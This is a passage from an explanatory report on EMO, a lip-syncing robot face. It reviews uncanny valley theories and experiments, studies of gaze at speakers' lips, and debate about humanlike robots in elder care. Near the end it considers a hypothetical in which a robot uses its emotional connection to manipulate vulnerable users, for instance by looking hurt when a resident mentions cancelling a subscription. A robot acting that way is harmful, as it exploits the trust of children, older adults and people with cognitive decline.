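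### What should happen when only the lips improve

Alexander Diel, a neuroscientist at LVR University Hospital Essen in Germany, told Science News Explores that research links the uncanny valley to prediction error, the brain's reaction to something that doesn't fit an expected pattern. People are so sensitive to faces that even small departures from the pattern seem wrong. On this account, better lip movements should usually make EMO less eerie, because they remove a source of errors. Any remaining eeriness should come in bursts, when the lips miss a "b" or the head jerks. But people's expectations depend on what they have already seen a face do. Lips that move like a person's may lead viewers to expect equally human eyes, which would make the same jerky eyes a bigger error.

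Another explanation is that a face becomes eerie when some of its features look more human than others. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) splits this idea into two versions. In the inconsistency version, any mismatch in realism is eerie, whether artificial eyes on a human face or human eyes on an artificial one. In the atypicality version, odd features such as hugely enlarged eyes are eerie, but only on a face that otherwise looks human. Earlier experiments gave some support to both.

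The two versions can predict opposite effects for EMO. If the problem is inconsistency, lifelike lips on a blue head with jerky eyes could be eerier than a crude jaw that suits the rest of the machine, but if it is odd features, replacing an odd mouth with a normal one should help. The inconsistency version is harder to apply when the robot talks, because a flapping jaw also clashes with fluent speech. Better lips match the voice more closely but the eyes less closely, and the theory doesn't predict which mismatch viewers mind more. Martina Mara, who studies reactions to humanlike robots at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, praised EMO's lip motion to Science News Explores but said that people usually respond to the consistency of the whole face.

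If eeriness comes from uncertainty about whether something is a person or a machine, EMO should cause little eeriness whatever its lips are like, because it is blue and has no body. Better lips would matter more on a version with natural skin and hair, where they could make the face harder to classify as human or machine. Experimenters can test this by timing how long viewers take to classify a face, since people take longer with ambiguous ones.

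The last explanation could apply even to a flawless face. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2012 that a machine seems uncanny if it appears to have conscious experiences, and a person seems uncanny if they appear to lack them. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, note that Gray and Wegner used videos of an android, a photograph of a man and a written text about a supercomputer, which had no face. If Gray and Wegner are right, lips that make EMO's words seem heartfelt could make it eerier even if every movement were perfect. The words would matter too, so EMO's pleading song should be eerier than a neutral script.

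### How the explanations have fared in experiments

Of the four explanations, category uncertainty has the weakest support. In *Familiar faces rendered strange* (2016), Chattopadhyay and MacDorman made the realism of images less consistent. Viewers then found the people and animals in them less familiar, colder and eerier, but not the objects. Another 2016 experiment, cited in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (2026), compared inconsistency with category uncertainty directly. Less consistent realism increased the uncanny valley effect, but greater category uncertainty did not.

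Strange-looking animals are another problem for the category explanation. Diel and colleagues found 18 measured effects for animals. All were statistically significant, and their average size was nearly twice the average across all studies. A distorted cat may unsettle viewers even though they have no doubt that it isn't human. Defenders could reply that viewers are unsure whether the cat is real or artificial, but this makes the theory harder to refute.

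Diel and MacDorman found support for configural processing, which means seeing a face as a pattern of relations among its features rather than as separate parts. This would explain why people notice tiny displacements in a face that they would miss in a house. It also suggests that viewers can't judge EMO's lips entirely apart from its eyes and cheeks.

The evidence about minds is mixed. Diel and colleagues report that other researchers have replicated Gray and Wegner's findings. In the meta-analysis, measures of whether something seemed alive or able to have experiences showed the largest average effect of any group of measures, but that average came from only six results. When a seventh result, strongly in the opposite direction, was included, the average fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.

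Looking thoughtful does not seem to make a robot eerie. Hiroshima University described a test in which 89 online workers watched an android called Nikola make three expressions while apparently considering an answer. They judged a furrowed brow the most thoughtful and human-like, and also less eerie. Signs of a mind are therefore not always unsettling, which doesn't contradict Gray and Wegner, because their proposal concerned feeling more than thinking.

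### Whether the valley appears reliably

Two meta-analyses published in 2022 seem to disagree about the uncanny valley because they asked different questions and covered different experiments. Diel and colleagues found a large effect, while Mara, Appel and Gnambs, in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, found no dip.

Mara and colleagues included only studies in which people met or saw real robots and rated them on the Godspeed scales, a standard questionnaire that measures human likeness and likeability separately, usually from 1 to 5. They found 49 such studies, with 3,556 participants and 131 robot ratings. Likeability rose with human likeness, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the human-likeness scale. It did not fall after that, but there were few ratings beyond that point. A third of the ratings were for NAO, a small plastic robot that is clearly not human,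 and hardly any robot averaged more than 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness. Mara and colleagues therefore concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the drop that Mori predicted.

Mara and colleagues found that moving robots scored 0.35 points higher than still ones for human likeness but no higher for likeability. Robots that talked or made sounds were 0.27 points more likeable than silent ones, but not reliably more human-like. Mori had expected movement to deepen the valley, but Mara and colleagues found no sign that it changed the shape of the curve. This is weak evidence about EMO's lips because the study compared moving robots with still ones, not good movement with bad, and only 19 of the ratings were for still robots. The median sample was also small, at 21 people.

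Diel and colleagues instead searched for experiments designed to test the uncanny valley, and found 72 with usable results. These included distorted photographs, computer-generated characters and images that blended one face into another, as well as robots. To combine different rating scales, they converted each result into a standardised difference, d, and corrected it slightly for small samples to get Hedges' g. For experiments in which the same people rated both faces, which were the majority:

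d = (m₁ − m₂) / ½(s₁ + s₂)

g = d × (1 − 3/(4df − 1))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average ratings of the two faces, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and df is the degrees of freedom, which grows with the sample size. Suppose 60 people give one face an average eeriness of 4.2 and another 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2 for each. Then d is 1.0, and the correction reduces it to about 0.99. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large.

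The average effect size across 247 effects was 1.01, which is probably too high because small studies tended to report larger effects. Without the 66 least precise results, the average fell to 0.68, which is still substantial. The researchers also had to leave out 26 otherwise eligible studies that gave too little information, mostly about effects that were not significant. A separate check of the distribution of p-values gave no sign that the effect was merely a product of selective publication.

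Where possible, Diel and colleagues separated the two sides of the valley. The average gap was 1.34 between a face in the valley and a real human, but only 0.64 between a face in the valley and a less human-like one. The smaller gap is the most relevant figure for EMO because people tend to prefer humans to almost any artificial face, which could produce the larger gap even without a valley.

Some of the disagreement between the meta-analyses comes from measuring different feelings. Diel and colleagues found that positive ratings such as "likeable" were especially poor at detecting the near side of the valley, the side that Mara's team was looking for. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, published in December 2025, used network meta-analysis, which can rank several options even when few experiments compared all of them together. Avatars of medium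 realism were eerier than both cruder and more realistic ones, as Mori's curve suggests, but attractiveness and trustworthiness rose with realism. A robot could therefore become both more likeable and eerier as it becomes more realistic.

The uncanny valley is reasonably well established for eeriness and for pictures designed to produce it. The evidence is thinner for existing robots shown under controlled conditions. When Diel and colleagues included only experiments that compared existing faces and used standardised images, three studies remained, and the average effect of 0.82 was no longer statistically significant. They had only one paper on meetings with a physical robot, and it also showed no significant effect. Without human-likeness ratings for EMO, it is unknown whether it belongs among the well-studied robots on the rising part of the curve or beyond them.

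### Faces, voices and the McGurk effect

If mismatched features cause eeriness, a mismatched face and voice should cause it too. Mitchell and colleagues tested this in 2011 by pairing a robot and a human figure with both a human and a synthetic voice. The robot with a human voice and the human with a synthetic voice were eerier than the two matched pairs. This suggests that giving a robot a more human voice can make it eerier if its face isn't similarly human. However, as Kätsyri and colleagues pointed out, the experiment used only one robot and one person, so the result could be peculiar to either of them. When Diel and colleagues pooled studies of mismatched faces and voices, the average effect was not statistically significant. The same was true of studies that swapped features between faces, although distorting a face's features produced the largest effect of any method.

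Synthetic voices heard without a face seem not to produce an uncanny valley. The 95 adults in *The Human Takes It All* found them less eerie and more likeable the more human they sounded. A designer choosing EMO's voice from recordings alone would therefore pick the most human one, but Mitchell's result suggests testing the voice together with the face. If EMO's voice sounds fairly human, its learned lip movements may reduce a mismatch between voice and face that the loudness baseline leaves in place, though the Columbia study did not test this.

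Lip movements can change what people hear. In the McGurk effect, described in 1976, a listener hears a recording of "ba" while watching lips say "ga", and often perceives "da" because the brain combines the sound and the lip movements into a third syllable. A robot that leaves its lips open on a "b" could therefore make the word sound wrong as well as look wrong. However, most McGurk experiments use isolated syllables, and in ordinary sentences the context would usually reveal the right word. The effect also doesn't show that such a robot would seem eerie.

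Well-timed lip movements do not always help people follow speech. In *Impact of visual mouth image presentation on speech perception in noise*, a 2026 study, people with normal hearing and people with cochlear implants listened to speech in background noise. Video of a real speaker's face helped them understand it, but an animated avatar did not, even though its mouth shapes followed the phonemes. Without sound, people could lip-read almost nothing from the avatar. The researchers suspected that the animation had blurred the transitions between mouth shapes. Another group had previously found that a different animated head did help listeners, so not all artificial faces have this problem.

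EMO blends its movements to avoid sudden jumps. Nobody has published a test of whether people can lip-read it. Such a test would be useful because it doesn't depend on taste. If people understood more words in noise when they could see EMO's mouth, its lips would be conveying information about speech, though they might still be eerie.

### Speech that is out of time with the lips

The most direct experiment on lip sync and the uncanny valley used a video-game character. In *The effect of onset asynchrony in audio-visual speech and the Uncanny Valley*, Tinwell, Grimshaw and Abdel Nabi (2015) showed 113 male students short videos of a human actor and of Barney, a realistic character from the game *Half-Life 2*. Both said "the cat sat on the mat" in the actor's voice, with neutral expressions. The sound was either in time with the lips or 200 or 400 milliseconds early or late. Each student saw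 all ten videos in random order and rated them on nine-point scales, where higher numbers meant more familiar and more human-like.

| Timing of the sound | Familiarity, Barney | Familiarity, actor | Human likeness, Barney | Human likeness, actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ms early | 3.97 | 6.19 | 3.90 | 7.81 |
| 200 ms early | 4.18 | 6.43 | 4.13 | 7.89 |
| In time | 4.59 | 7.00 | 4.55 | 8.35 |
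| 200 ms late | 4.47 | 6.76 | 4.35 | 8.15 |
| 400 ms late | 4.06 | 6.34 | 3.96 | 7.83 |

Mistimed sound made both speakers seem stranger and less human. At 200 milliseconds, early sound was significantly worse than late sound, but at 400 milliseconds it made no significant difference whether the sound was early or late. The effect of late sound at 200 milliseconds was small, and for familiarity it was significant only in a one-tailed test. This asymmetry fits everyday experience, since light travels faster than sound and people are used to seeing a distant event before hearing it. Television standards similarly allow sound to run up to 125 milliseconds behind the picture but only 45 ahead. Tinwell and colleagues recommended a tighter limit for virtual characters.

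A robot's speech is more likely to come before the matching lip movements than after them, because a loudspeaker responds faster than motors and silicone. Hu and colleagues do not report how far EMO's speech and lip movements remain out of sync, or which comes first.

The table also shows that good timing made only a small difference. With the sound in time, Barney was still rated 2.41 points less familiar than the actor. Barney's familiarity rating was only 0.62 points higher with the best timing than with the worst, about a quarter of that gap. For human likeness, the gain was about a sixth of the gap. Even with the sound 400 milliseconds early, the actor seemed much more familiar and human than a perfectly timed Barney. If EMO were similar, accurate lip sync would help, but most of the difference between the robot and a person would remain.

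Bad timing affected the actor about as badly as it affected Barney, and a statistical test found no difference between them. These results don't support Tinwell and colleagues' suggestion that early sound is especially uncanny in virtual characters. Poor lip sync seems to make any speaker strange, including a real person, so it can be unpleasant for reasons that have little to do with nearly human faces.

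The experiment is a limited guide to EMO because it used only one character and one sentence, and nearly all the participants were men aged 18 to 30. They rated the speakers on a scale from "very strange" to "very familiar" and were not asked about eeriness. Nearly nine in ten were advanced gamers, and some of them may have recognised Barney, which would have made the character seem more familiar for reasons unrelated to its lips.

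### When the rest of the face lags behind

Parts of a face can also move out of sync with each other. In *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions*, Diel, Sato and colleagues (2023) showed 64 Japanese volunteers videos of a person, a computer-generated face and the android Nikola, which has 35 air-powered actuators under its skin. Each face smiled or looked angry. In some videos, the upper half of the face started moving 250 milliseconds late on the right and 500 milliseconds late on the left. In others, these delays were doubled. The volunteers rated how uncanny each face was on a scale from 0 to 100.

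Nikola's smile became clearly more uncanny when the upper face lagged, by 0.87 standard deviations with the shorter delay and 0.67 with the longer one. Nikola's angry face was reliably more uncanny only with the longer delay, by 0.78 standard deviations. Delays also made the human and computer-generated smiles more uncanny, though to a lesser degree, and had no clear effect on the computer-generated angry face. The longer delay may have had a smaller effect on Nikola's smile because each video lasted only 1.25 seconds, which left the upper face little time to move after a one-second delay.

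The Nikola experiment is the best experimental evidence that realistic lip movement might not be enough to keep EMO from seeming uncanny. Nikola's mouth moved on time, but people found the android more uncanny because other parts of its face moved late. EMO has a milder version of the same problem, with lifelike lips but slightly jerky eyes and head. The comparison isn't exact, since Nikola looks like a child with natural skin, was making expressions instead of talking, and had delays far longer than any that observers have noticed in EMO.

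To test whether people were reacting to the pattern of the whole face, Diel, Sato and colleagues also showed every video upside down, which disrupts configural processing. The results only partly supported configural processing as an explanation. Turning the videos upside down reduced the effect of the delays for the human's anger and Nikola's smile, as the theory predicts, but not for the other expressions.

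Recent work on talking robots also supports the idea that the whole face matters, although it usually measures realism. When Zhang and colleagues tested robot conversations, the mouth-only version scored about 1.8 to 2.6 points lower than the full version, and it also scored lower than the version with a still neck. Carl Strathearn, a roboticist who built earlier lip-syncing robot heads, said the eyes and mouth were the two key areas in the BBC Science Focus article *Lip-syncing robot gets one step closer to crossing the uncanny valley*.

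However, adding movement can also make a character eerier. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, describes an experiment by Qiao and Eglin with a silent computer-generated human. Moving the head made the character less eerie, while adding facial expressions made it more believable but slightly eerier. Many studies of robot faces would have missed this increase in eeriness. For *SingingBot* (2026), for instance, people watched seven-second clips of a robot face singing and rated its realism, emotion and lip sync, but not its eeriness.

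Singing may itself improve how people see a robot. Schachner and colleagues ran two experiments, with 192 and 160 participants, on an android that moved with or without apparent musicality. In one, they put headphones on the moving android, implying that it was hearing music the viewers couldn't. In both, people rated the android warmer and more competent when it seemed more musical. The headphones didn't improve the android's movements, so what people thought it was doing must have affected their judgement. The Science News Explores reporter who didn't find EMO creepy was watching it sing, and might have felt differently about ordinary speech.

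### Pepper's mistakes and people's trust

People can lose trust in a robot even when its face isn't uncanny. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (August 2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues described an experiment they had published in *Science Robotics*. Fifty people talked and made joint decisions with the childlike robot Pepper. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions.

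The researchers recorded how much people said they trusted Pepper and how often they took its advice. They also measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, and tracked brain oxygen with a forehead sensor. Pepper's errors reduced people's trust in it and its influence on them, whether or not it was expressive. But when an expressive Pepper made errors, people's oxytocin rose, and those with higher levels trusted it less and followed its advice less often.

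That is the reverse of what oxytocin's reputation as the "love hormone" would suggest. Ayaz and colleagues interpret the hormone as tracking suspicion instead of affection. Expressive behaviour may lead people to treat a robot as a social partner and so take its rudeness more personally. But the link between oxytocin and trust is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the hormone caused the suspicion. The estimated correlation is also likely to be imprecise. For example, if half of the 50 people met the expressive robot and the correlation among them were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.75.

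The finding most likely to apply to EMO is that a talking robot has to converse well, because lifelike behaviour did not protect Pepper from the consequences of its errors. This problem can't appear in Columbia's videos, since EMO speaks prepared sentences and nobody has to rely on what it says. If the team connects EMO to a chatbot, as Hu hopes to, it will sometimes interrupt people or give bad advice, and its expressive face may change how they react.

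The experiment provides no evidence about lip sync, including whether mistimed lip movements raise oxytocin, because Pepper's mouth doesn't move. Its errors were in what it said and when, and its expressiveness came from gestures, nods and gaze. Ayaz and colleagues also did not describe measuring eeriness. Pepper charmed the reporter who found Sophia and Ameca creepy, so people can probably distrust a robot that doesn't unsettle them.

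Eeriness may also do less harm than designers fear. *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, a 2026 study of AI doctors with different avatars, found that people rated the human-like doctor as moderately eerie, but those who found it eerier did not rate its competence significantly lower (correlation −0.19). Judging from the statistics, the sample was probably only about 40 people, too small to rule out a modest effect.

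### Which explanation fits the reactions to EMO

People would probably disagree about EMO even if it were firmly in the uncanny valley. Suppose its average eeriness rating were 0.64 standard deviations higher than a simpler mechanical head's, which is the average difference Diel and colleagues found for the near side of the valley. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of EMO would give a higher eeriness rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the simpler head only about 67% of the time. With a difference of 1.01 standard deviations, the figure would be 76%. The split between reporters therefore doesn't show whether EMO is in the valley.

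The explanation that people are disturbed because they can't tell whether something is human or robot fits what reporters wrote least well. No reporter seems to have been unsure what EMO was. Live Science opened its article by asking whether readers could be certain that the person talking to them was not a robot, but this was a worry about the future.

Prediction error and mismatched features have better experimental support, and could explain why someone might admire the lips but dislike the face. They fit the complaints about AheadForm's M1 particularly well, because viewers objected to its blinking and fixed gaze. They fit the reactions to EMO less well. The Science News Explores reporter noticed the mismatch between smooth lips and jerky eyes but was not unsettled by it, while BGR's reporter was unnerved without mentioning any mismatch.

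The idea that machines unsettle people by seeming to have minds better fits the writers who were troubled by how much EMO gets right. It could also explain why a plea for emotion would disturb one listener and amuse another, depending on how seriously each took it. But VICE's reporter worried about deception, which doesn't require a robot to feel anything, and BGR's reporter gave too little detail to show whether EMO's apparent mind was the problem.

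Mismatched features are therefore the best-supported reason to expect EMO to unsettle some viewers, but the few published reactions are too brief to confirm that these features did unsettle anyone. The team could make the explanations easier to tell apart by smoothing the movement of EMO's eyes and neck without changing its words. This would make the robot less eerie if the mismatch account is right, but might make it eerier if the mind account is right, because EMO would seem more alive.

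## What the researchers want lifelike faces for

The Columbia team wants EMO to seem alive because they hope people will connect with it. Hu and colleagues describe their work as part of an effort to build robots that connect with people as well as do useful jobs. They also warn that others could exploit this connection, especially with children and older people, who are among the intended users.

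### The case for a humanlike face

Lipson said in Columbia Engineering's announcement that humanoid robotics concentrates on legs and hands, but that facial expression is equally important whenever a robot deals with people. The researchers call it the missing link of robotics. Hu added that much of human communication happens through the face, and that robots do not yet use this channel.

In their paper, Hu and colleagues argue that lip sync is essential if people are to become more willing to talk to humanlike robots. People can understand speech better when they see it as well as hear it, and they easily notice when the two disagree. A robot whose lips don't match its voice will therefore look lifeless, however advanced its appearance, and people may lose interest in it or stop trusting it. This is a good reason to make a humanlike face's lips match its voice, but it doesn't explain why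 a robot needs a humanlike face, since people already talk to phones and smart speakers, which have no faces.

Lipson described humanlike robots to Science News Explores as the next step in how people communicate with computers, after punch cards, screens of text, and graphics and touchscreens. Martina Mara agreed that such robots can be more intuitive, even for people without technical skills. This could matter in elder care, since someone who struggles with a touchscreen already knows how to talk to a face. But a voice assistant has much the same advantage, so the face has to add something to the voice.

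In the announcement, Hu said that combining lip sync with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini would deepen the robot's emotional connection with people. Hu also said the robot's gestures would suit the conversation better as the chatbot took more of the conversation into account. For example, a robot might look concerned when someone mentions an illness they first described half an hour earlier. EMO's published lip-sync method can't do this, because it moves the mouth without using the meaning of the words.

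The announcement lists entertainment, education, medicine and elder care as likely uses. The paper also suggests that such robots could slow cognitive decline in older people. Hu and colleagues cite two papers for their list of uses, one about a robotic tutor and the other a review of social robots for education. Neither title mentions older people, so the claim about cognitive decline seems to be more a hope than a finding. To test it, researchers could follow older people for a year or more, giving some of them EMO and others the same chatbot with a voice but no face. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the robot's face or from regular conversation.

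Eeriness would also matter more for some of these uses than for others. A theme park might welcome a slightly creepy singing head, but a nursing home would not, because some residents couldn't easily get away from it. Live Science wrote that robots' effectiveness in education, medicine and elder care will depend on how well they match human facial expressions. The claim is plausible for companionship but less so for teaching, where a robot with a simple face might do better than a lifelike one if it explains things more clearly.

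### From copied expressions to speech

EMO is the latest in a series of robot faces. In 2021, Boyuan Chen, Hu, Lipson and two colleagues published *Smile Like You Mean It*, about a robot face that used learned models to copy people's expressions. Lipson and another group published *Facially Expressive Humanoid Robotic Face* the same year. Hu and colleagues cite both papers where they criticise traditional robot faces for having too few degrees of freedom and relying on cables, so EMO's mouth partly corrects the lab's own earlier designs.

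A robot that copies a smile has to see it first, so its own smile comes late. In Columbia's announcement of Emo, *Robot, can you say 'Cheese'?*, Evarts (2024) wrote that delayed mimicry looks disingenuous. Emo predicted a smile about 840 milliseconds before it appeared, so it had time to smile along with the person. One model predicted the expression from the tiny facial changes that come before it, and another produced the motor commands to match it.

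Emo learned from nearly 800 videos of people making expressions. In thousands of tests with other videos, it correctly predicted and matched more than 70% of the expressions, according to Science News. That success rate may understate how much the errors matter, because a robot that smiles at the wrong moment, such as when someone is about to cry, may seem worse than one that smiles late or not at all.

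Evarts also wrote that a simultaneous smile feels more genuine because the robot must correctly infer the person's emotional state, but the method doesn't seem to require this. A forced, polite smile may begin with much the same movements as a happy one, and EMO could match either without recognising the difference. Similarly, its lips can follow a sentence in Arabic without the robot understanding a word. The lab has improved the form and timing of facial movements, but Hu's proposed chatbot would have to supply any understanding behind them.

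The two researchers were already thinking about companionship in 2024. Hu told Science News that future versions could provide connection in an epidemic of loneliness, and imagined complaining and joking with the robot late at night in the laboratory. Lipson told Evarts that robots might offer companionship, assistance and "even empathy", and imagined that talking to one could feel like talking to a friend.

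In later interviews, Lipson has talked more about robots' bodies in general. On the Lab to Market Leadership podcast, in an episode from about May 2026 titled *Why Great Labs Need Breadth*, he said that the AI part of robotics was basically solved but the body was still decades behind. Physical movement is harder because many muscles must move at once, mistakes are expensive and nobody can speed up the real world to collect data faster. The plan for EMO fits this view, since it would combine a capable chatbot with a much less mature face.

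Lipson nevertheless expected the same AI techniques, with more computing power, to solve physical intelligence in the early 2030s. That is possible if robots improve much faster than they have so far, but it is hard to reconcile with a gap of decades. He also said in the interview that no one can tell in advance which research will have an impact, and that some projects that had seemed important had none. The same caution should apply to the prediction made in January that all humanoid robots will have faces.

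On 2 November 2026, Columbia Engineering (2026) released the first episode of its podcast *Moonshot*, in which Mike Massimino interviews Lipson. According to its description, the episode covers creativity, the difficulty of physical AI and how engineers might work with AI on new designs. The description doesn't mention EMO or faces and gives no sign that Lipson has changed the January prediction.

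### How much people look at a speaker's lips

Hu and colleagues write in the introduction to their paper that lips get about 50 to 55% of people's attention, but they limit this claim to noisy surroundings. They cite a 1998 experiment that also measured gaze in quiet conditions, where people looked at the mouth only about 35% of the time.

The much lower figures in Live Science match those of Vehlen, Spenthof and colleagues, who recorded where women looked during a real conversation for *Evaluation of an eye tracking setup for studying visual attention* (2021). Live Science reported that people spent 10 to 15% of their face-looking time on the mouth, but in the study those percentages were shares of all the time spent listening. The mouth's share of face-looking time was slightly higher, at about 11 to 17%.

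| | 1998 experiment | Vehlen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 English speakers and 5 Japanese speakers | 42 women, average age 23 |
| What they watched | Videos of a speaker, from life size to about five times life size | A woman sitting opposite them |
| Background noise | Four levels, from none to a loud party | None added |
| What counted as the mouth | Everything below the midpoint between the eyes and the mouth | Points within 2° of the mouth and closer to it than to the eyes or nose |
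| Time on the mouth | About 35% without noise, 55% with the loudest noise | 10–15% |

Noise explains much of the difference. When recorded voices and music made the speaker hard to hear, participants in the 1998 experiment looked at the mouth more, presumably because it helped them follow the words.

The two studies also defined the mouth area differently. In 1998, the researchers counted every glance as either eyes or mouth, so a glance at the chin or the tip of the nose could count as the mouth. Vehlen and colleagues counted the nose and the rest of the face separately. Their participants spent 87% of the listening time looking at the face, with 46% on the eyes and 41% on the rest of it. If that 41% had all counted as the mouth, the mouth's share of the time on the face would have been 47%. The 1998 figure of 35% falls between this and the 11 to 17% for the mouth alone. The two studies'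 findings on where people look when it is quiet may therefore differ very little.

The situations were different too. The people in the 1998 experiment watched recordings and answered questions about the exact words, such as whether the speaker had said "wide" or "white". They answered with hand gestures because talking would have shifted their eye-tracking goggles. The women in the 2021 study spent about 17 minutes taking turns answering questions with a research assistant, who could look back at them. Their conversation is closer to how people would use EMO, although older people or men might look at a face differently.

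People also vary widely around the average. Rogers, Speelman and colleagues (2018), in *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction*, found that during a first conversation some people looked mainly at the eyes, some looked mainly at the mouth, and others divided their time between the two. Each person's pattern was stable. Participants thought eye contact took up about 70% of the conversation, but it never exceeded 45%. Casual impressions of how much people watch lips are therefore unreliable.

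Lipson's argument depends on the assumption that a facial feature's share of people's gaze determines its share of the uncanny valley problem. If that were true, the eyes would be three to nearly five times as important as the lips in a quiet room.

But the reasoning itself is weak, because people can notice things they aren't looking at directly. In the 1998 experiment, participants looked at the eyes about 45% of the time even with the loudest noise, and even when the projected face was too large for them to see the eyes and mouth sharply at once. When the researchers examined two participants more closely, they found no link between where the participants looked and which sound the speaker was making. Viewers may therefore notice EMO's lips staying open on a "b" without looking at its mouth.

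When people look at a speaker's lips may matter more than how much they look at them overall. In 2003, Lansing and McConkie found that viewers looked mainly at the eyes before and after a sentence but at the mouth while the speaker was saying it. If people do the same with EMO, they will be watching its lips when errors in their movement are most likely. This is a better argument for lip sync than the claim that half of people's attention goes to the lips, but it doesn't show how much of any eeriness comes from the lips.

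### Whether a simpler face would do

Mara's point that people respond to the consistency of the whole face counts against treating the lips as the main problem. The researchers can partly answer this, since Lipson said in the announcement that robots must move both their eyes and their lips properly, and the university described lip sync as one part of a broader ability to communicate. However, the lab has published its work on smiles and speech separately. An obvious next step would be for EMO to hold a conversation in which it had to speak, look at the other person and smile at the right time.

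Alexander Diel raised a more basic objection, telling Science News Explores that robots don't have to reproduce the mechanics of a human face, because a smiley on a screen can be likeable without risking the uncanny valley. The smiley avoids that risk because it is simple, and people have few expectations about how its mouth should move. Realistic computer-animated people can seem uncanny even on a screen.

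The best argument for realistic lips over a simple smile is that they show which sounds a robot is making, which might help someone follow its speech in a noisy room. But a drawn mouth can show sounds too. EMO's software already produces a video of its face speaking before the motors move, and a screen could play that video without motor delays or resistance from silicone skin. A physical face therefore has to offer something else, such as solid features that people can see from any angle or a stronger sense that someone is present.

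The team could test this by showing one group the robot and another the synthetic video on a screen the size of EMO's head, then comparing their reactions. A third group could talk to a simple cartoon face with the same voice. If people understood the cartoon as well as the robot and liked it as much, EMO's 26 motors would be hard to justify for elder care, though they might still be worth having for entertainment or research.

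Diel's suggestion would not remove the risk of attachment, and a likeable cartoon could increase it. Lipson pointed out that people have feelings for teddy bears, which look much less human than EMO. Mara worries more about highly humanlike designs because they encourage people to treat a machine as a person. People might become attached to such a robot or start to care about its "well-being", and Mara thinks society should consider carefully whether it wants this.

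### Trust, attachment and manipulation

If better lips made EMO less eerie, they could also make people trust it too much. Hu and colleagues warn that someone could exploit a robot's emotional connection with unsuspecting users to win their trust. They also warn that even well-meant robots could strengthen emotional attachments at the expense of normal relationships. They consider children, older adults and people with cognitive decline especially at risk of manipulation and misplaced trust.

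The researchers hope to use lifelike faces in education and elder care. A connection with the robot that persuades a lonely care home resident to do memory exercises could also persuade them to keep paying for a subscription, especially if the robot looks hurt when they mention cancelling. Hu and colleagues say that designers must guard against manipulation, but they don't propose specific rules or tests. They also have little evidence about how older people respond to the robot, since hardly any of the people who judged its videos were over 45.

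EMO's demonstrations are also inconsistent about whether it has feelings. According to the test sentences it has no emotions, but the song is a plea for them. Adults watching a film will probably understand the song as fiction, but a child or a person with dementia might not, particularly if a robot in their home said something similar.

People don't automatically trust an expressive robot. In the experiment with Pepper, Ayaz and colleagues found signs that its expressiveness made people more suspicious when it made errors. But this suspicion protects only people who notice the errors, and a manipulative robot could be perfectly fluent and polite.

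Lipson has also expressed concern about people forming emotional connections with machines instead of with other people. This seems at odds with the hopes for companionship Lipson and Hu described in 2024. Both views could be right if the robot adds to someone's social life without replacing any of it. Researchers could test this by recording how much time people spend with friends and family before they get a robot and again several months later. A drop in the group with robots, but not in a similar group without them, would support Lipson's concern.

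Lipson may have raised this danger before. Columbia Engineering's *Roboticist Hod Lipson Featured in New Bloomberg Docuseries* (2024) quotes him as saying that "AI will kill us with love". In the announcement of EMO, he called the technology powerful and said that researchers had to proceed slowly and carefully.

### What the blue skin can protect against

EMO's bluish skin is the most concrete safeguard the team has described, but the researchers have given two reasons for the colour. In 2024, Hu told Science News that the blue face would help EMO avoid the uncanny valley. He argued that people who expect a robot to look human will always find some difference, but they can think of a blue one as "a new species". In 2026, Lipson said the colour was meant to keep people from mistaking the robot for a person.

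Hu's reason fits poorly with the 2026 goal of crossing the uncanny valley. A robot presented as a new species doesn't have to meet a human standard, so it can avoid the valley without crossing it. But the lip-sync project uses a human standard for the robot's mouth. Once its lips move like a person's, viewers may start comparing the rest of its face with a person's too. Hu wanted to avoid that comparison, and the blue skin may no longer prevent it.

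Lipson's reason is compatible with crossing the valley in the weaker sense, where people know that EMO is a machine but feel as comfortable with it as with a person. This seems to be the most sensible version of the team's goal.

EMO's blue skin offers little protection against the dangers Hu and colleagues describe, because someone can know that EMO is a machine and still confide in it, buy what it recommends or prefer its company to a neighbour's. The team would need other ways to prevent misplaced trust, even if it made people comfortable with a visibly artificial face.

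The safeguard is also easy to remove, because the lip-sync method doesn't require blue skin. Another developer could use the method under natural-looking skin, which Hu's company AheadForm already puts on its robot heads.
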